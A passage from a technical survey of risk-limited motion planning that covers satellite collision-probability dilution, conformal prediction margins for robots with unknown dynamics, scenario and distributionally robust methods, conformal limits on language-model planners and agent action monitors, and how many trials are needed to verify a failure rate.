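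NASA's handbook also warns that maneuvering on poor data could make the situation worse, and tells operators to check first whether the data are good enough to act on. It describes a trade-off in timing as well. An early maneuver can be smaller, but most alarms disappear as new tracking data arrive, so an operator who waits may not have to move at all. *A Markov Decision Process Framework for Early Maneuver Decisions* (2025) treats the timing as a planning problem, using the standard probability of collision. Dilution matters more for early decisions because the error is usually larger then.

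### Errors in the calculation itself

Dilution occurs even when the operator knows the size of the error exactly and calculates correctly. A wrong error model is a separate problem. If the operator believes the error is 20 meters when it is really 200, and the estimated miss is 100 meters, the calculated probability is below one in a million. The correct error would give 0.11%, more than a thousand times as much.

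The usual formula can also fail because it assumes that the objects move past each other in straight lines. *Implementation Recommendations and Usage Boundaries for the Two-Dimensional Probability of Collision Calculation* compared a standard formula with simulations of about 44,000 approaches. The formula was accurate for most of them but occasionally gave a probability that was far too low. A further test can detect the large errors. Better formulas solve this problem but not dilution.

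Newman (2025) explains in *Excursus on Calculation Differences for Satellite Conjunction Risk Assessment* that NASA and the US Department of Defense may calculate different collision probabilities for the same approach because they use different data, and that neither is wrong. Under a limit of 1 in 10,000, one organization could therefore call for a maneuver when the other would not.

### Small obstacles and large errors

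For other planners, the danger of dilution depends on the shape of the hazard. Balch and colleagues attribute the effect to the collision region being bounded. In the earlier dive, the hazard extends downward from the seafloor without limit. At a planned altitude of 30 meters, the probability of being below the seafloor is 0.13% with an error of 10 meters and 38% with an error of 100 meters. The probability approaches 50% as the error grows, so worse data never make the dive look safer.

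A small rock in open water is more like a satellite. A planner that calculates the exact probability of hitting it could approve a route just because the vehicle's position is so uncertain. The p-Sulu planner avoids this by keeping a margin from one edge of each obstacle that always widens as the position error grows.

When the exact calculation is necessary, the operator can set a limit on the error as well as on the probability. For the two satellites in the example, with a combined radius of 10 meters and a probability limit of 1 in 10,000, the error must be no more than about 224 meters for the operator to detect at least 90% of direct hits.

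## A robot with unknown dynamics: limits estimated from data

The satellite operators' calculation depends on knowing the size of the tracking error, and a wrong value can change the result a thousandfold. In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) plan for a robot whose error distribution is unknown. They have only an approximate model of how the robot moves, such as a simulator with the wrong settings or a neural network trained on earlier drives. The robot must reach a goal region in time without hitting an obstacle, with a failure probability of at most α.

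The planner's safety margin is based on how far the real robot deviated from the model's predictions on past problems. A statistical method called conformal prediction converts these measured deviations into the margin.

### From past errors to a margin

Suppose the robot has made 19 runs, and the operator has recorded the error for each, meaning the largest distance between the robot's predicted and actual positions. The two largest errors are 2.6 and 3.1 meters. If the next run is like the earlier ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 errors. It exceeds 2.6 meters only if it is one of the two largest, which has a probability of 2/20. The robot will therefore stay within 2.6 meters of its predicted path with a probability of 90%.

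With n past errors, the operator sorts them from smallest to largest and uses number

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

as the margin, where the brackets mean rounding up. The errors don't have to follow a normal distribution. They only have to be exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. Larger errors always widen this margin, so poor data can't make a plan look safer, as they can for satellites.

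A limit of 1% requires at least 99 runs. The margin is then the largest of the 99 errors, and the next error exceeds it with probability 1/100. With 98 runs the probability would be 1/99, slightly over the limit, and there would be no larger recorded error to use. Similarly, a limit of 0.01% requires 9,999 runs.

With the minimum number of runs, the margin depends only on the worst run. To leave out the r largest errors as outliers, an operator needs at least (r + 1)/α − 1 runs, according to a formula in O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*. Leaving out one error raises the minimum for a 1% limit from 99 runs to 199.

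### Planning with the margin

Natraj and colleagues use the margin as follows:

1. Collect past planning problems, each with its own obstacles, start, goal and time limit.
2. For each problem, use the approximate model to find several command sequences that should reach the goal safely. Run them on the real robot and record the largest error in any of these runs.
3. Sort the recorded errors, one for each problem, and choose the margin q by the rule above.
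4. For a new problem, enlarge every obstacle by q and shrink the goal region by q.
5. Find a path on the altered map with the approximate model, using any planning method.

If the planned path stays clear of the enlarged obstacles and the robot stays within q of the path, the robot can't hit anything. As in the dive near the seafloor, no probabilities remain in the problem once the planner has its margin. The planner in the dive could choose a different margin for each step, but this one uses the same margin everywhere.

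Step 2 records the worst of several runs because the planner chooses its path only after it knows the margin. A margin based on one typical path might be too small for the path the planner chooses. In theory, the recorded error should be the largest among all command sequences that solve the problem according to the model, so that the planner's choice makes no difference. No one can run them all, so Natraj and colleagues ran ten per problem. The final path could still have a larger error than all ten, and the proof does not strictly cover that case.

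They tested the method in simulation on square maps 25 units wide with five round obstacles. One vehicle was a car that drove 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% slower than its model predicted. The other was a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, whose model was a neural network and which also met random disturbances. For each vehicle and each slowdown, they calibrated the margin on 100 problems and tested it on 100 new ones. The permitted failure rates ranged from 70% down to 10%.

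Both vehicles completed their plans more often than required at every limit. The quadrotor completed about 80% of its plans when the permitted failure rate was 70%, and all of them when it was 10%. Plans made for the same problems without a margin succeeded about 55% of the time. A stricter limit or a less accurate model widened the margin, so the planner found paths for fewer problems. Natraj and colleagues call this drop moderate for the car.

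The quadrotor failed much less often than the 70% limit allowed, so the method is conservative. One reason is that the worst of ten runs usually has a larger error than the one path the robot follows. Another is that the quadrotor's error combines position with tilt and speed, although only position determines whether it hits an obstacle.

The slow car shows another weakness of conformal prediction, which uses only the size of the errors and therefore keeps a wide margin in every direction. The car turns exactly as planned but covers less ground, so its actual path is a copy of the planned one, shrunk toward the start. At a planned distance of 20 units from the start, the car is 1 unit short with a 5% slowdown and 4 units short with a 20% slowdown. A margin of 4 units would reduce the radius of a goal region from 5 units to 1. An engineer who looked at the recorded runs would notice that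 the car always falls short by the same percentage, and could correct the model to remove the error.

### What the probability covers

Natraj and colleagues point out that the limit applies to the average over planning problems, not to each problem separately. Suppose 90% of a robot's problems are on dry floors and 10% are on wet ones. A margin of 1 meter might always be enough on dry floors but never on wet ones. That margin would meet a 10% limit, but a robot about to cross a wet floor would be certain to stray outside it. The plan for the rover in the cave had the same weakness.

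The operator could calibrate separately for wet floors, but would need 99 runs on wet floors for a 1% limit. If only one problem in ten has a wet floor, collecting those runs would take about 990 problems. Further distinctions, such as between rough and smooth floors, would raise the number again. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) consider an average guarantee natural for deciding whether to deploy a system across a population, but less informative about a particular action in a particular situation.

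The probability is also an average over the calibration runs the operator might have collected. If the 99 runs happen to include no large errors, the margin will be too small. With n runs, the true probability of exceeding the largest error has a (1 − ε)ⁿ chance of being above ε. For 99 runs, the chance is 37% that it is above 1% and 14% that it is above 2%. An operator who wants to be 95% sure that the true probability is at most 1% needs 299 runs.

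Test results also vary. In *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (2025), a robot's mapping succeeded 93.4% of the time across 61 test environments, below the 95% target. The paper attributes the shortfall to the limited number of calibration and test environments. The robot still completed 98.4% of its missions.

Natraj and colleagues measured task completion only for problems where the planner found a path. The 10% limit covers all problems, including those where the robot never sets off. If the planner finds paths for only half the problems and all the large errors fall in that half, 20% of the robot's trips could fail. This did not happen in their tests, but their proof doesn't rule it out. *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (2026), a paper on planning for damaged robots, states the same limitation for its own method and notes that a planner can achieve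 zero loss by declining every mission.

None of these guarantees holds if conditions change. If the operator calibrates the margin while the car is 5% slow and the car later becomes 20% slow, the margin is still about 1 unit but errors can reach about 4. The operator cannot detect this change from the old runs, so they have to keep checking new errors against the margin.

### When the plan changes the data

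Sometimes the planner causes the change. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) considers a self-driving car that passes a pedestrian. The car predicts the pedestrian's path and keeps a margin around it. If past data show small prediction errors, the car narrows the margin and drives closer. The pedestrian then moves out of the way, which makes the old prediction less accurate and the new margin too small.

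Their method starts with a margin that is known to be large enough. After each batch of runs, the planner calculates the margin q that the latest data call for. It then adds an allowance for how much the other party's movements could change when the car changes its plan. If q is smaller than the current margin r, the next margin is

$$r_{\text{new}} = \frac{q + \kappa r}{1 + \kappa},$$

where κ is an upper bound on how far the others' paths can shift for each meter by which the margin changes. In a simulation with six quadrotors, the first margin was 8 meters, κ was 0.6 and the data called for 1.31 meters. The next margin was therefore (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6, or 3.8 meters. After five updates it was about 1 meter.

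In the pedestrian simulation, the target was for the pedestrian to stay within the margin of the predicted path in 90% of runs. The cautious method met this target throughout and settled at a margin of 0.78. Two methods that never updated their data used a margin of about 0.54, and the pedestrian almost always went outside it. A method that updated its data but did not account for the change of plan had the same problem in the early rounds and recovered once its margin settled. The quadrotors did not collide under any of the methods, because the other aircraft had learned to avoid collisions themselves.

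The cautious method requires a bound on how strongly others react. This bound is hard to justify for real pedestrians, although Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating it from data. Other methods do not need the bound but guarantee less. According to *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one earlier method guarantees that repeated updates eventually converge but not that each new plan meets the limit, and another provides only a long-run average guarantee.

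A planner can also underestimate risk when it chooses among plans by their test results. Suppose it has 100 candidate policies, each with a true risk of 2%, and tries each one 100 times. About 13 of them will show no failures. A planner with a 1% limit would pick one of these, although the policy's true risk is twice the limit.

Prinster and colleagues avoid this by starting from a policy that already meets the limit. They cap how much more likely the new policy can make any action than the old one did. They raise the cap in steps from its lowest value, reweight the old policy's data to estimate the risk at each step, and stop before the estimate exceeds the limit. The actual risk can exceed the limit slightly, by an amount that depends on how much a single observation can change the cap. In a test where the task was to design artificial sequences that resemble biological molecules, an uncapped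 program soon produced unusable sequences more than 80% of the time, while the cap let the user control that rate.

### Planning against sampled disturbances

The scenario approach is another way to plan without a known error distribution. The planner collects samples of the uncertain disturbance, from records or a simulator, and looks for the best plan that is safe under all of them. Particle control also plans against samples, but it allows violations in a fraction of them up to the risk limit.

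If the problem is convex and the plan consists of d numbers, the average risk of the resulting plan is at most

$$\frac{d}{m+1}.$$

This follows from the same ranking argument as before. In a convex problem with d unknowns, at most d of the samples determine the best plan, and removing the others would not change it. A new disturbance can violate the plan only if, when added to the m samples, it would be one of those that determine the best plan. All m + 1 samples are equally likely to be among these, so the probability of a violation is at most d/(m + 1).

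For a plan with 20 commands and a limit of 1%, the planner needs 1,999 samples. To be 95% sure that the limit holds for the particular samples it drew, it needs about 2,800. With the 20 particles that Ono and Williams used for their dive, the formula would guarantee only that the average risk was at most 20/21, or about 95%, even if the plan had to be safe under every particle.

Conformal prediction needs only 99 runs because it estimates a single number, the margin. The scenario approach needs more data but can find a better plan, since the plan can pass close to an obstacle wherever no sample pushes the vehicle toward it. O'Sullivan and colleagues prove that the two methods are closely related. Choosing a conformal margin is a scenario problem with one unknown, so d = 1 and the formula again gives 99 samples for a 1% limit.

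The scenario approach requires independent samples from the same distribution as the disturbances the vehicle will meet. The planner must also know how the vehicle responds to each disturbance, which Natraj and colleagues do not know. The formula doesn't apply directly when a vehicle can pass an obstacle on either side, because the problem is then not convex. The computation grows with the number of samples, because every safety condition is repeated for each sample. For a limit of 0.01%, the plan with 20 commands would need 199,999 samples.

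### Guarding against every nearby distribution

Distributionally robust planning allows for the possibility that the data give a misleading picture of the disturbances. The user defines a set 𝒫 of distributions that might be the true one, and the planner has to meet the limit for all of them:

$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \Pr\nolimits_P(\text{violation}) \le \Delta.$$

(A limit on conditional value at risk offers similar protection, but against a different set.)

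The set could contain every distribution with a given average and standard deviation. The table compares the margin the planner then needs from a straight boundary with the margin for a normal distribution, both in standard deviations.

| Risk limit | Normal distribution | Any distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.1% | 3.1 | 31.6 |
| 0.01% | 3.7 | 100 |

In the dive, where each step had a 0.25% share of the risk limit, the margin for a 10-meter error would grow from 28 meters to 200.

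The set could instead contain every distribution that is close to the data. Closeness can be measured as the average distance the recorded positions would have to move to produce the other distribution. Suppose the user allows an average of 5 centimeters, and every recorded position is 5 meters from an obstacle. In the worst distribution in the set, 1% of the probability has moved the full 5 meters and the rest has stayed where it was, so the plan just meets a 1% limit. For a limit of 0.01%, the vehicle would have to stay 500 meters away.

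These margins are very wide because they guard against the worst distribution in the set, which is usually implausible. But the limit still holds if conditions change, as long as the new distribution is also in the set. More data can justify a smaller set and therefore a narrower margin, but someone still has to choose the set's size. Natraj and colleagues note that the distributionally robust planners DR-RRT and WDR-X also rely on a known model to calculate how disturbances affect the robot's path.

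### Language models with a stated failure rate

Researchers have also used conformal prediction to limit how often language models that plan fail. In *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025), a small language model controls a robot on a grid and chooses among six actions at each step. It keeps every action in which its confidence exceeds a threshold, and asks a person to choose if more than one remains. This procedure comes from KnowNo, a 2023 planner. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that KnowNo's guarantee is also an average. Wang and colleagues used past missions to set the threshold so that the correct action would be among those kept at every step in at least 95% of new missions. In tests, the model and the person together produced a correct plan in 98.7% of missions. The model asked for help at 9.7% of steps and finished only half of the missions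 without help. Before it was trained for the task, it met the limit only by asking for help at every step.

*G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) limits the probability that an agent using software tools does any harm during a task, such as leaking private data. A separate program scores each action and stops the agent if the score is above a threshold, which the researchers set using 492 logged tasks. That many tasks can support a limit no lower than 1/493, or 0.2%. In tests with two language models, the average rate of harm stayed below every limit shown, although at strict limits the program stopped almost every task. The limit covers only the kinds of harm that the researchers' rules detect. For comparison, the researchers also limited the average share of harmful actions in each task. That limit held too, but in three of four cases the agent did harm in as many tasks as it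 did with no safeguard (13.3% of tasks in two cases and 22.5% in the third). *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies its limit to each action of an agent that operates a phone, so the risk over a whole task can be much higher.

### Thirty thousand trials

An operator can check a stated probability by testing the finished system. If the true probability of failure is p, the system completes n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000, the operator needs enough trials that a system with exactly that risk would pass all of them at most 5% of the time:

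$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^n \le 0.05.$$

This requires 29,956 trials without a failure. At ten minutes each, they would take about seven months of continuous operation. If one trial fails, the operator needs about 47,400 in total. As a rule of thumb, the number of failure-free trials needed is three divided by the probability limit, so a limit of one in a million would require about three million.

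Published tests use far fewer than 30,000 trials. The quadrotor completed every plan at the strictest limit Natraj and colleagues tried, but there were at most 100 plans. A hundred successes in a row show with 95% confidence only that the risk is below 3%. Simulation makes 30,000 trials practical, but the results are only as good as the simulator, and Natraj and colleagues' method is for robots without an accurate simulator.

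A planner can state a much smaller probability if it assumes a distribution for the errors. A hundred runs can estimate a standard deviation to within about 7%. If the errors are normally distributed, the planner can then set a margin of 3.7 standard deviations for a risk of 1 in 10,000. But a hundred runs will rarely include an error that large, so they provide almost no evidence that the normal distribution is accurate that far from the mean.
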